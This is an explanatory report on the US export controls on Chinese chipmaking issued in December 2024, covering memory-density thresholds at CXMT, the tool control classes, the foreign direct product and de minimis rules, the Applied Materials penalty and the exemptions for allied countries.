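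The chip's cells were only about 5% larger than the December limit on cell area. The chip also shows the gap between the roadmap and real production, since a six-square cell at 16 nm would occupy 0.0015 µm² and CXMT's is 30% larger. Cells cover only about half of the chip, and other circuits and wiring take up the rest, which helps to explain why the density was further from its limit than the cell area.

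CXMT's previous generation, G3, had a feature size of 18 nm. Li, reporting the TechInsights analysis for DIGITIMES Asia, wrote that G4's cells are 20% smaller than G3's, so a G3 cell must have measured about 0.0025 µm². TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes an earlier chip, CXMT's first product in DDR4, the preceding memory standard. The company made that chip with a 22 nm process.

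| CXMT chip | Cell area (µm²) | Density (gigabits per mm²) | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DDR4, 22 nm | 0.0045 | 0.102 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| G3, 18 nm | About 0.0025 | Probably below 0.239 | Advanced | Ordinary | Advanced |
| G4 DDR5, 16 nm | 0.0020 | 0.239 | Advanced | Ordinary | Advanced |

BIS did not name the factories that had prompted the correction, but the new limit of 0.0026 µm² would again class both of CXMT's later generations as advanced, though G3 falls only just under it.

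Sellers had to apply the December limits from 31 December 2024 until the stricter ones took effect on 31 January 2025. During that month, a factory making only G4 chips did not count as advanced on a literal reading of the limits, although BIS can also tell a particular seller that it needs a licence for a particular customer. A month is too short to order and build most chipmaking tools, but long enough to ship spare parts and materials already in stock.

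CXMT has since moved further past the threshold for advanced memory. The South China Morning Post reported that its DDR5 range included a 24-gigabit chip, which would have to cover at least 120 mm² to stay within the density limit. Li reported that CXMT planned mass production at 15 nm in late 2026.

The density test is harder to apply when old chips are stacked. Two of the 22 nm DDR4 chips in a stack would hold 0.204 gigabits per square millimetre, just over the limit of 0.20. If the stack is inside a package, the seller has to use the package's area, which could bring the figure below the limit, but a stack of four would exceed it unless the package had more than twice the area of a chip. The wafer factory would still be making only ordinary chips. The packaging plant might rely on an exclusion in section 744.23 for assembly, testing and packaging that do not "alter the integrated circuit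 technology level". The regulation does not specify whether stacking alters that level, but sellers who are in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

### Judging a factory from outside

To apply this definition, a seller needs to know what happens inside a particular building. The regulations define a "facility" as a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose, according to the National Law Review. A company can therefore have an advanced factory and an ordinary one on the same site, with different rules for each. Two of the eight red flags that BIS added in December 2024 address the opportunities for evasion this creates.

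Red Flag 20 applies when a factory orders equipment designed for advanced-node production that it would not need at its stated level of technology. BIS treats the mismatch as a sign that the factory makes advanced chips or intends to. Many of these tools need a licence for any Chinese factory, but the mismatch also matters for other sales to the same customer. If the factory is advanced, routine supplies such as chemicals and spare parts need licences too.

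Red Flag 27 applies when a bridge, tunnel or other link connects the customer's building to one that makes advanced-node chips. Otherwise, a manufacturer could buy tools for the "ordinary" building and pass wafers through the link for some production steps. BIS treats the two buildings as a single factory unless the seller or the factory obtains an advisory opinion confirming that the customer's building does not count as advanced. This flag is stricter than most because the seller cannot resolve it through its own inquiries. But a company could avoid it by trucking wafers between unconnected buildings. The seller would then need a licence only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the second building was doing.

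Teardowns are of limited help because analysts can measure a cell only after the chip is on sale, when the factory already has the tools to make it. The measurements identify the manufacturer and the process, but not the building where the chip was made. A list of a factory's equipment may not settle the question either, since many tools work for both older and newer generations. A toolmaker whose engineers install and service machines on site can learn much more than a company that only delivers chemicals.

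In comments on the 2022 rule, exporters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that two sellers could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions, and the more cautious one would lose the business. Others warned that a seller in doubt would abandon a lawful sale, or apply for a licence it did not need and lose the order while waiting. BIS was also concerned about unnecessary applications and expected published guidance to reduce them, as guidance had under an earlier rule on military customers. It agreed that naming companies on the Entity List was preferable where possible, but said the list would never be complete and sellers would still have to do their own checks. For an unlisted company such as CXMT, sellers have reason to know from published measurements that it makes advanced DRAM, but they still have to find out where it does so.

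## Chipmaking tools: two levels of control

A seller of the most sensitive chipmaking tools needs a licence to supply any factory in China, whatever the factory makes. In the December package, BIS reserved this treatment for tools "used exclusively or designed specifically" for advanced-node production. It created a looser class for tools that help make advanced-node chips but also have legitimate uses in older production. BIS judged that these tools did not justify a China-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial.

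The stricter class consists of parts of control numbers 3B001 (manufacturing equipment) and 3B002 (test and inspection equipment). The looser class consists of two new numbers, 3B993 and 3B994.

| Buyer in China | Stricter class (3B001, 3B002) | Looser class (3B993, 3B994) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory known to make only ordinary chips | Licence | No licence |
| Factory whose chips may or may not be advanced | Licence | Licence |
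| Factory known to make advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
| Footnote 5 entity | Licence | Licence |
| Company that will use the item to develop or make chipmaking tools | Licence | Licence, unless a temporary general licence applies |

The table assumes that the tool is subject to the EAR, which is not true of every foreign-made tool.

Some entries in 3B001 and 3B002 fall outside the stricter class. The China-wide requirement applies mainly to etching and deposition tools, the best lithography machines, some cleaning tools, and equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. In 3B002, it applies only to machines that inspect EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Most of the other entries have older controls that cover more countries. BIS can still approve exports under the China-wide requirement, and it reviews applications case by case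 if the buyer is an ordinary factory and no restriction on users or uses applies.

BIS gave nearly the same reason for creating the two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994. The shorter one, 3B994, covers certain ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, and optical machines that measure the three-dimensional shape of transistors. It applies only to equipment for volume production, and BIS treats it more leniently than 3B993 when some allied companies ship tools from abroad.

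### The seven items that moved

BIS counted 24 newly controlled types of tool, but it also loosened controls on seven items by moving them from 3B001 to 3B993. An American seller no longer needed a licence to ship these seven to an ordinary, unlisted factory in China. BIS explained that manufacturers use them for many generations of chips and had long used them in ordinary production.

| Item | Old entry | New entry |
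|---|---|---|
| Etching of deep, narrow holes in insulating material | 3B001.c.1.b | 3B993.c.1 |
| Deposition of silicon-carbon films with the help of highly reactive particles | 3B001.d.14 | 3B993.d.1 |
| Deposition of silicon-carbon films on many wafers at once | 3B001.d.16 | 3B993.d.2 |
| Less advanced immersion lithography | 3B001.f.1.b.2.b | 3B993.f.1 |
| Annealing, which heats metal until it flows and fills gaps in the wiring | 3B001.o.1 and o.2 | 3B993.o.1.a and o.1.b |
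| Removal of residue and copper oxide before copper is added | 3B001.p.1 | 3B993.p.1 |
| Dry cleaning of oxide from the wafer surface | 3B001.p.3 | 3B993.p.3 |

BIS's version of this table shows the second annealing entry moving to 3B993.o.2, but the legal text puts it in 3B993.o.1.b. Entry o.2 is a new control on machines that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for less than two milliseconds.

BIS added nine entries to 3B001 and a greater number to the new, looser control numbers, 3B993 and 3B994. Sellers of tools in the looser class still have few exceptions available when they do need a licence. For shipments to China, BIS allows only a narrow exception for government use, and it excluded both new control numbers from the exception for restricted factories.

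### How the thresholds work

BIS set two levels of control for several kinds of tool. Sellers need a licence to sell the most capable machines anywhere in China, but for the next most capable they need one only for some buyers and uses.

| Tool | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Alignment error of 1.50 nm or less | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
| Nanoimprint lithography | Alignment error below 1.5 nm | Above 1.5 nm, up to 4.0 nm |
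| Deposition of insulators for DRAM | Holes more than 200 times as deep as wide | More than 50 times as deep as wide |
| Silicon-carbon film deposition | Openings narrower than 35 nm | Openings narrower than 70 nm |
| Dry etching with rapid gas changes | Gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds | Under 500 milliseconds |

Most of these entries also set other conditions, and a machine is covered only if it meets all of them. An etching tool in the last row, for example, falls under 3B001 only if its wafer holder has at least 20 separately heated zones, and under 3B993 only if it has at least 10.

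**Etching for HBM.** A new entry in 3B001 covers machines that cut the holes for through-silicon vias. It applies to machines that etch more than 7 micrometres (µm) of silicon a minute, make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide (for example, 50 µm deep and 5 µm wide), and keep the variation in depth across the wafer to 2% or less.

BIS chose the ratio because it believed advanced packaging uses holes of this shape and older processes do not. The limits on speed and uniformity relate more to mass production. A manufacturer could cut the same holes with a slower machine that the entry does not cover, but would need more machines for the same output. BIS also added the tools that later etch away the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias.

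**Nanoimprint lithography** machines press a patterned template into a soft material on the wafer instead of projecting the pattern with light. BIS classifies them by overlay, the error in aligning a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The new entry in 3B001 covers errors below 1.5 nm and the new entry in 3B993 covers errors above 1.5 nm, so a machine rated at exactly 1.5 nm falls under neither. It may still need a licence under an older part of 3B001, which covers imprint tools that can make features of 45 nm or less.

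**Deposition for DRAM.** The charge a DRAM cell's capacitor can hold is proportional to its surface area multiplied by the dielectric constant of its insulator, a measure of how well the material helps the capacitor hold charge. If shrinking the cell cuts this area by 20%, an insulator of the same thickness needs a dielectric constant 25% higher to hold the same charge (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Manufacturers also gain area by building capacitors in deep holes, and the controlled tools coat their walls. A hole 30 nm wide would be 1.5 µm deep at a depth-to-width ratio of 50:1 and 6 µm deep at 200:1.

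BIS associated the 200:1 ratio with three-dimensional DRAM, but described ratios above 50:1 as characteristic of advanced DRAM, so by BIS's own account the looser entry covers a tool for advanced memory. The wording of both entries also differs from BIS's explanation. BIS wrote that the insulators require two metal precursors (the chemicals that supply the metal), but the legal text covers machines that inject "more than two", which, read literally, excludes a machine that injects exactly two.

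3B993 covers inspection machines that are designed to find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers at least 300 mm across and that use either light with a wavelength below 400 nm or one of several kinds of electron-beam system. BIS considered this sensitivity critical for advanced production. The older and much less restrictive 3B992 covers optical inspection tools that find defects of 600 nm or less. Inspection tools help engineers find the production steps that are ruining chips, so a factory without them would probably take longer to raise the share of chips that work.

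### Multipatterning and the weak point in the line

BIS's distinction is hardest to defend for lithography. A scanner projects a pattern through a lens onto light-sensitive material on the wafer. In an immersion scanner, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine print finer patterns. BIS estimates the smallest feature a scanner can print by multiplying the light's wavelength by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, which describes the range of angles from which the lens can focus light.

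The result for an immersion scanner with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35 is about 36 nm, which is within BIS's limit of 45 nm. A dry scanner with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nm, which is outside it. At 36 nm, the immersion scanner can print lines about 72 nm apart from centre to centre.

A factory can get around this limit by multipatterning, which means building up one dense pattern in several rounds. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The scanner prints every second line and then, after further processing, prints the lines in between. If the lines in each set are 72 nm apart, the lines in the combined pattern are 36 nm apart. In another version, the factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. This version relies more on deposition and etching than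 on a second exposure.

With two masks, the second set of lines has to land accurately between the first. Suppose the finished lines and gaps are each 18 nm wide. An alignment error of 1.5 nm, the largest that 3B001 covers, changes the gaps on either side of a line to 16.5 and 19.5 nm. An error of 2.4 nm, the largest that 3B993 covers, changes them to 15.6 and 20.4 nm. The less accurate scanner will probably spoil more chips, but the 0.9 nm difference does not by itself rule out multipatterning.

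Multipatterning also takes more scanner time. A scanner that can expose 200 wafers an hour can complete only 100 an hour if the layer needs two exposures. Add-ons that speed up existing scanners are therefore valuable, and BIS put them in 3B993 if they increase the number of wafers per hour by more than 1%. The increase can be averaged over any period, so a seller cannot avoid the control by citing a smaller gain over a whole year. Some add-ons for the best scanners may fall under 3B001 instead, because it also covers accessories specially designed for the tools it lists.

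BIS moved less advanced immersion scanners to the looser class, even though it acknowledged in the same rule that multipatterning lets older lithography machines make advanced-node chips. Its reason was that these scanners also have ordinary uses. Factories use them, for example, to make 28-nanometre logic chips, which US rules treat as ordinary if their transistors are planar. A China-wide licence requirement would burden sales for such uses, which BIS did not intend to stop. Known advanced factories still need a licence for every tool subject to the EAR.

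The objection is that BIS classifies a scanner by its own accuracy, while chip quality depends on the whole factory. Separate measuring tools can detect alignment errors and send corrections to the scanner. Hard masks, tough carbon layers that protect parts of the wafer during etching, help preserve very small features. BIS recognised that both matter for multipatterning and added controls on them, but it put the measuring tools and many of the hard-mask tools in 3B993 as well. An ordinary factory can therefore acquire much of the equipment for multipatterning without a licence.

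Such a factory would need a licence to use the same scanner for advanced-node chips, because BIS counts a change in how a buyer uses an item as a transfer within a country. Under a new red flag, the seller must also resolve the matter before servicing a tool that someone has altered for a more advanced use. But BIS or the toolmaker has to find out about the change, and by then the factory has the machine. The looser controls therefore work better against factories already known to be advanced than against those planning to become so.

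The line also looks uncertain elsewhere in 3B993. BIS described the plasma-doping machines it added there as tools for treating the sides of three-dimensional transistors, and any logic chip with such transistors counts as advanced. The machines may have other uses, but BIS did not identify any when it explained the entry.

### The temporary general licence for work in China

BIS also restricts supplies to companies in China that make chipmaking tools. Under section 744.23, a seller needs a licence for any item on the control list that will help develop or produce specified tools or their parts in China. The December package extended this rule to work on 3B993 and 3B994 tools. It also removed a limit that had confined part of the rule to equipment for making circuits on wafers, rather than equipment for later steps such as packaging. BIS said this would simplify compliance and reduce the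 risk that buyers would divert supplies from one kind of tool to the other.

On its own, the rule would also disrupt American and allied toolmakers that have parts made in China. BIS addresses this with a temporary general licence in General Order No. 4, in a supplement to part 736 of the EAR. The licence lets sellers ship certain less sensitive items without applying each time. The recipient must be developing or producing the parts or equipment at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or a partner country. That company must not be majority-owned by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

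For example, an American toolmaker could use the general licence to send an eligible item to a Chinese workshop that was making a component for the toolmaker. If the workshop needed the same item for an order from a Chinese toolmaker, the licence would not apply. The licence protects existing supply chains, but the workshop may still gain experience useful to its Chinese customers.

The December package added nine entries in 3B993, all of 3B994 and some related software and technology to the list of items eligible for the general licence. It added none of the seven items that had moved from 3B001. The general licence lifts only the restriction on toolmaking, so a seller still needs any licence that the Entity List or the China-wide controls require.

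A separate provision allows companies that operate in China but are headquartered elsewhere to assemble, test and distribute products containing HBM. If the finished product is an AI chip or another listed computing item, its final user must be outside the restricted country groups and must not belong to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Other products, such as consumer electronics, can go to users anywhere, including China.

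In places, the general licence as written is narrower than BIS seems to have intended. The December text lists the etching tools for through-silicon vias as eligible, but does not remove the separate China-wide requirement for them. The HBM provision also fails to cover HBM, because it overcomes the licence requirement in one paragraph of the regulations while the requirement for HBM is in another. BIS plainly meant to cover HBM, since it wrote special conditions and an expiry date for it.

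Both the toolmaking and HBM provisions expire on 31 December 2026. BIS does not appear to have extended them by early December. Its rule of 19 November 2026 amended ten parts of the regulations, but not part 736. BIS could still extend the provisions late. In December 2024, it gave the least restricted toolmaking items another year to avoid disrupting chip supply chains. But it chose not to extend a parallel provision for AI chips beyond the end of 2025 because the companies using it had obtained other permissions. If the remaining provisions lapse, companies that rely on them will need individual licences or another authorisation from 1 January 2027.

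## When a foreign-made tool falls under US law

US controls on chipmaking tools apply only to tools that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The December package added two foreign direct product rules and two matching de minimis provisions to bring more foreign-made tools under US law. Whether they cover a tool depends on its type, its destination or buyer, how it was made and what it contains.

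Even a tool that these provisions cover may not need a licence, for example if it ships from an exempted country such as Japan or the Netherlands.

### Two rules for two groups of tools

The tool rule, section 734.9(k), covers the stricter class of tools, which need a licence for any factory in China. It applies if the seller knows the tool is going to Macau or a D:5 country, whoever the buyer is.

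The Footnote 5 rule, section 734.9(e)(3), covers most other chipmaking tools on the control list, including many older types, but only for certain buyers. In December 2024 those buyers were the 16 entities that BIS had marked with Footnote 5. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine new entries and seven existing ones. The current text, in BIS's *Part 734*, adds unlisted factories in Macau or a D:5 country that make advanced-node logic chips or DRAM, but not factories whose only advanced product is NAND flash.

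| | Tool rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | The stricter class, in parts of 3B001 and 3B002 | The rest of 3B001 and 3B002 except masks; most of 3B991; all of 3B903, 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994 |
| What the seller knows | The tool is going to Macau or a D:5 country | The sale involves a Footnote 5 entity or an unlisted factory making advanced logic or DRAM |
| Matching de minimis provision | 734.4(a)(8) | 734.4(a)(9) |

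The two lists of tools do not overlap, which leaves a small gap. If a Footnote 5 entity orders one of the most advanced deposition machines for a plant in China, the tool rule applies. Neither new rule applies if the plant is in Malaysia, because Malaysia is not a D:5 country and the Footnote 5 rule does not cover that type of tool.

The Footnote 5 rule also covers indirect sales. It applies if the listed entity is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. It also applies if the seller knows the item will go into a part or machine that the entity makes, buys or orders. For example, a Korean company might sell a controlled component to an equipment builder in Singapore. If the Korean company knows the builder will install it in a machine for a Footnote 5 factory, the rule covers the component.

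BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out all the foreign direct product rules side by side. The older rules for entities marked with Footnote 1 or 4 can cover any kind of item, while the Footnote 5 rule covers only tools. Neither of the new rules covers foreign-made software or technical information.

### Three links to American technology

To fall under US law, a foreign-made tool must be of the right kind, have the right buyer or destination, and have one of three possible links to American technology or software.

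The most direct link is through technology. A tool qualifies if it is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* explains that a direct product is the immediate result of using the technology or software, and that this result can be a process or service as well as a physical item. A Korean company would make such a product if it built an etching machine from listed designs licensed from an American partner. For the tool rule, the technology or software must fall under 3E992 or 3D992. The Footnote 5 rule has a longer list.

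A tool made outside the United States can also qualify through a plant link, which exists if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine can be enough. But all the listed technology and software is in the electronics category, and most of it is for chipmaking equipment. An American-designed lathe would therefore not normally create a plant link, even if the toolmaker used it to cut every metal part.

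The last possibility is a component link, where the tool contains something made in a plant of this kind. This link matters most in practice because almost every chipmaking tool contains chips, and chip factories are full of the equipment that the listed technology is for.

### How one chip can bring in a whole machine

Suppose an American company uses listed technology to design an etching machine, and a factory in Taiwan uses the machine to make a controller chip. A Korean company buys the chip and installs it in an advanced deposition tool. If the Korean company sells the tool to a factory in China, the tool is subject to the EAR, even though no American company takes part in the sale and neither the chip nor the tool has been in the United States. This is true wherever the etching machine was built, as long as it is the direct product of US-origin technology.

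In BIS's comparison, only the two tool rules have a component link. The other rules depend on how the item itself was made. The advanced computing rule, for example, covers Korean HBM because American machines help make it. The component link combines this focus on how something was made with the de minimis principle that a part can bring a whole machine under US law. The part does not have to meet a minimum value or be important to the machine.

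A chip creates a component link if an American machine is used at any stage of its production. BIS specified in a note to both rules that production includes making the circuits on the wafer and assembling, testing and packaging the chip. A chip made in a European factory entirely on Japanese and European machines would therefore create a component link if it were tested in Malaysia on a machine that is the direct product of listed US technology.

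A toolmaker cannot tell by examining a chip whether it was made with tools subject to the EAR. BIS therefore added Red Flag 26, which applies to any foreign-made tool that contains a chip and is of a type covered by either rule. The seller must treat the chip as a warning that the tool has a link to US technology, and resolve that warning before shipping the tool. BIS said its assessment of supply chain data had found that certain US-origin tools, and foreign-made tools subject to the EAR, were widespread in chip factories. It concluded that any chip could be presumed to have been made with at least one of them, but published no figures.

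The red flag alone does not make a tool subject to the EAR. If a seller could prove that none of a tool's chips had been made, packaged or tested on qualifying equipment, there would be no component link through the chips. This is very hard to prove, because a modern tool has chips in many of its controllers, sensors and power supplies, and a single chip that used qualifying equipment is enough to create the link. Even if half the world's chips came from supply chains free of that equipment, which is far more than BIS's finding implies, the chance that 20 randomly chosen chips in a tool were all free of it would be about one in a million (0.5^20). Faegre Drinker (2024) concluded from BIS's explanation that the agency intends the rules to apply broadly.

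BIS provides a model certificate that a toolmaker can ask its suppliers to sign. A supplier who signs it states that its product would be subject to the EAR if sent to a destination or user covered by one of the foreign direct product rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence on its own. It is more useful for confirming that a product would be subject to the EAR than for ruling that out. BIS can settle the question itself by notifying a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR.

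### Zero de minimis for tools with American chips

The component link covers only parts from plants outside the United States. If an American company makes, packages and tests a chip entirely in Texas, the chip does not create a component link, however much American equipment the factory uses.

BIS dealt with this through the de minimis rule. Sections 734.4(a)(8) and (a)(9) remove the minimum threshold for tools that contain a US-origin chip listed in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the control list (electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security). BIS wrote that it wanted to control tools with American chips to the same extent as tools under the two new foreign direct product rules.

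Paragraph (a)(8) applies to the stricter class of tools going to Macau or a D:5 country, unless BIS has excused the shipment from the China-wide licence requirement. Paragraph (a)(9) applies to other chipmaking tools going to Footnote 5 entities. BIS's current text also applies (a)(9) to unlisted factories in Macau or a D:5 country, but only if the seller knows the tool will be used to make advanced logic chips or DRAM. The Footnote 5 rule is slightly broader because it covers a tool for an ordinary production line if advanced chips are made elsewhere in the same facility.

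The de minimis provisions depend on where the chip originated, while the component link depends on how a part was made:

| Chip in the tool | Zero de minimis | Component link |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chip made, packaged and tested in the United States | Yes | No |
| Chip designed by an American company but made and packaged in Taiwan on US-designed equipment | Probably not, because it is foreign-made | Yes |
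| Listed chip made in Texas and packaged in Malaysia on US-designed equipment | Probably | Yes |
| Unlisted chip made, packaged and tested in the United States | No | No |
| Unlisted chip made in Taiwan on US-designed equipment | No | Yes |

Read literally, the regulations summarized in the last two rows treat a simple, unlisted chip from Taiwan more strictly than the same chip from Texas. BIS probably did not intend this, but it should seldom matter, because few tools would contain only unlisted American chips.

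BIS also wrote in its explanation that the provisions would cover tools containing US-origin chips "or other components", but the legal text mentions only chips. An American valve or metal chamber therefore counts only towards the ordinary percentage threshold.

In section 734.4(a)(3), BIS had already set a zero threshold for less advanced immersion lithography machines that will help to develop or produce advanced-node logic chips. This rule does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put that equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a BIS footnote.

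### A $10 million tool with one $5 chip

Suppose a company in South Korea builds a $10 million deposition tool and sells it to an unlisted factory in China that makes only ordinary chips. The tool contains one $5 American chip listed in Category 3 of the control list. Assume the tool has no other link to the United States and South Korea has no equivalent control on it.

1. **Origin.** The company built the tool in South Korea from Korean parts, apart from the chip. The tool is neither US-origin nor in the United States, so it is not subject to the EAR on either ground.
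2. **The ordinary threshold.** For China, the controlled US content would have to exceed 25% of the tool's value, or $2.5 million. The chip accounts for 0.00005%. The company could install 500,000 of these chips without exceeding the threshold. If the chip would not itself need a licence for China, it would not normally count towards the total at all.
3. **Type of tool.** The tool meets the description of a stricter-class deposition machine in 3B001.d, so the relevant provision is section 734.4(a)(8).
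4. **Destination.** The company knows that the tool is going to China, which is in Country Group D:5. South Korea is not an exempted country.
5. **The chip.** It is a US-origin chip in Category 3, and (a)(8) has no minimum value. The whole $10 million tool is therefore subject to the EAR.

Under the ordinary rule, the company could have kept the tool outside US law by limiting the value of its American parts. Under (a)(8), it would have to remove the chip, and even that might not be enough. If the replacement chip came from a Taiwanese factory with US-designed equipment, that component would keep the tool subject to the EAR under the tool rule.

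### Changing the example

Other changes to the tool or the buyer give different results. Each row below changes the original example only as stated.

| Change | Subject to the EAR? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No chips or other semiconductor parts | No | The tool has no remaining link to the United States |
| Only foreign chips, with no qualifying equipment used at any stage | No | There is no US-origin chip and no component link |
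| Older tool, under 3B992, for the same ordinary factory | No | The tool rule does not cover the tool, and the Footnote 5 rule does not cover the buyer |
| Older tool, under 3B992, for a Footnote 5 entity | Yes | Section 734.4(a)(9) applies |
| Older tool, under 3B992, for advanced DRAM production at an unlisted factory | Yes, since January 2025 | Section 734.4(a)(9) now covers this use |
| Older tool, under 3B992, for an unlisted factory whose only advanced product is NAND | No | The January 2025 change covers only logic and DRAM |

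Red Flag 26 does not apply to an item without chips, but the item may still fall under US law. The component link covers any part made by a qualifying plant, and similar factories make lasers and single power transistors, which are not integrated circuits. A complete production tool almost certainly contains some electronics, so the question is more likely to arise for components sold separately, such as a specially designed metal part for a machine's chamber.

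A chip can also have a component link even if the factory that made it owns no American-branded machines. A Japanese machine that is the direct product of listed US-origin technology would be enough to create one. To establish that a chip was made "without US tools", the seller would need to know what technology is behind the factory's equipment, and behind the equipment of the companies that packaged and tested the chip.

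When the buyer is unlisted, whether a foreign-made tool falls under US law usually depends on the type of tool. The buyer in the original example was unlisted and made only ordinary chips, but the tool was still subject to the EAR because the stricter provisions depend on destination. With an older tool, the seller has to know what the factory makes. A seller needs a licence to supply an advanced NAND factory in China with any item subject to the EAR, but that requirement does not apply to a foreign-made tool outside US law.

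### Enforcement and the Applied Materials case

BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty under either new rule. In 2026 it penalised Applied Materials over tools finished in South Korea, but on the older ground that the equipment was of US origin. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company made or attempted 56 unlicensed shipments of ion-implantation equipment to SMIC and its subsidiaries between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million, and BIS set the penalty at twice that value, $252.5 million.

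Applied Materials had begun building the equipment in Massachusetts, then sent the partly built modules and the remaining parts to South Korea for final assembly and testing. It believed that this work made the equipment foreign under the "substantial transformation" test from customs law. BIS replied that the export regulations contain no such test. The company had started production in the United States to fill SMIC's orders, and virtually all the parts came from there, so the equipment remained US-origin. The 25% threshold therefore did not apply, because it covers only foreign-made items.

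Each implanter also needed an outer enclosure and an automated unit called a factory interface. The company had these parts made in Asia and shipped from Singapore, and BIS accepted that they were outside US law at the time. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* notes that BIS has since claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign-made tools in shipments involving SMIC. The factory interface almost certainly contains chips, so it could now be subject to the EAR if it met the description of a covered tool or component and went to a SMIC company with a Footnote 5 mark.

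The case also supports part of BIS's argument for covering foreign-made tools. According to BIS's order, Applied Materials stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in ion-implanter sales to SMIC and knew that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold there. One of its managers warned in January 2021 that several rivals were already offering SMIC immediate delivery. A control limited to American products could have reduced the company's sales without depriving SMIC of equipment for long.

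### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

States usually regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own citizens and companies abroad. A Korean company's sale of a Korean machine to a Chinese factory does not fit easily into either category. When the link to the United States is a component, the American claim depends on a chip in the machine, or on equipment that another company used to make the chip.

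The Reagan administration made a similar claim in 1982, when it tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment based on US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the measure violated international law, and several European governments told their companies to honour their contracts. The United States lifted the restrictions that November.

BIS argued that it should treat a foreign-made chipmaking tool like an American one if the manufacturer used US technology directly, or if the tool contained "a critical component" that nobody could have produced without US technology.

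This argument is strongest for the technology link. A toolmaker that builds a machine from American designs has a direct connection to American know-how, and usually a contract with the company that supplied it. The argument is weaker for the component link, because the rules do not require the component to be critical. A chip that controls an indicator light counts as much as the machine's main processor. A chip made with American equipment also counts even if it could have been made without it.

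The broader wording is simpler to apply and much harder to avoid. If BIS covered only "critical" chips, each toolmaker would have to judge which ones qualified, and could redesign its machines to do without them. But the broader wording also covers machines with only a trivial connection to the United States.

BIS also said that it had limited the rules to particular tools, destinations and buyers, and had given sellers time to adjust. BIS generally reviews licence applications for a tool covered by the Footnote 5 rule case by case if a foreign product outside the licence requirements would do the same job. It expected the HBM controls, the new red flags and the two tool rules to add only 75 licence applications a year in total. That figure is consistent with narrow controls, but it does not count sales that companies would abandon without applying.

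Toolmakers have a commercial reason to avoid American parts if those parts bring their machines under US law. *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that American toolmakers are watching the foreign direct product rules closely. Applied Materials says it does half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and KLA and Lam Research have also invested heavily in factories abroad. CSET attributes much of this offshore production to older motives, such as being closer to customers in East Asia and finding skilled staff. The new rules make offshore production less useful for avoiding US controls, because a tool assembled in Singapore can still be subject to the EAR.

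The component link also reduces the benefit of replacing American chips with foreign ones. To avoid it, a toolmaker would need chips from a supply chain that uses no qualifying American equipment at any stage. That would be very difficult now, but the component link gives China another reason to develop such a supply chain. If China succeeds, the link will cover fewer tools.

Foreign companies and governments could not comment formally before the rules took effect, because BIS relied on exemptions from the usual requirement to propose a rule first, including one for military and foreign affairs. BIS invited comments afterwards, and its Federal Register entry lists 13 for the whole interim final rule, including the HBM and software provisions. There may have been so few partly because the home countries of the largest foreign toolmakers were exempt.

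The diplomatic objection is that the United States is using its technology to decide other countries' export policies. Under the tool rule, BIS also exempts shipments from unlisted countries, but only if they have adopted controls equivalent to those of the United States. Their governments can then make this licensing decision themselves. BIS sees the condition as a way to keep foreign sales from undermining its controls, but governments that would have chosen a different policy have reason to see it as pressure.

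Some in Washington want to apply more of that pressure to allies. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for much broader country-wide restrictions on tools. It wanted the United States to extend these restrictions to allies' tools through a foreign direct product rule if the allies did not adopt matching controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a more cautious proposal in April 2026, urging the US government to work with Japan and the Netherlands on closing gaps in their controls and to raise the possibility of acting unilaterally (FDD 2026). It noted that ASML had serviced equipment already installed in China and that Tokyo Electron had sold key inputs to Chinese companies.

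## The exemption for Japan, the Netherlands and other allies

The tool rule covers almost any modern machine of the specified types that a foreign company sends to China, but BIS exempted the countries whose companies sell most of these machines. For example, one of ASML's best immersion scanners, shipped from the Netherlands to an ordinary chip factory in China, is normally subject to the EAR because of the chips inside it. ASML still needs no US licence under the China-wide requirement, although it may need a Dutch one.

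BIS could require licences for Japanese tools by removing Japan from the list of exempted countries in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR. It would not have to write a new foreign direct product rule or find new links to American technology. It issued the December package without proposing it first, so it could probably make this change quickly too.

The exemption covers shipments into China but not transfers within it. A Chinese factory would therefore need a US licence to resell a Dutch deposition machine of the stricter class to another Chinese factory. BIS explained that moving a machine from a warehouse to the factory it was always meant for does not count as a transfer.

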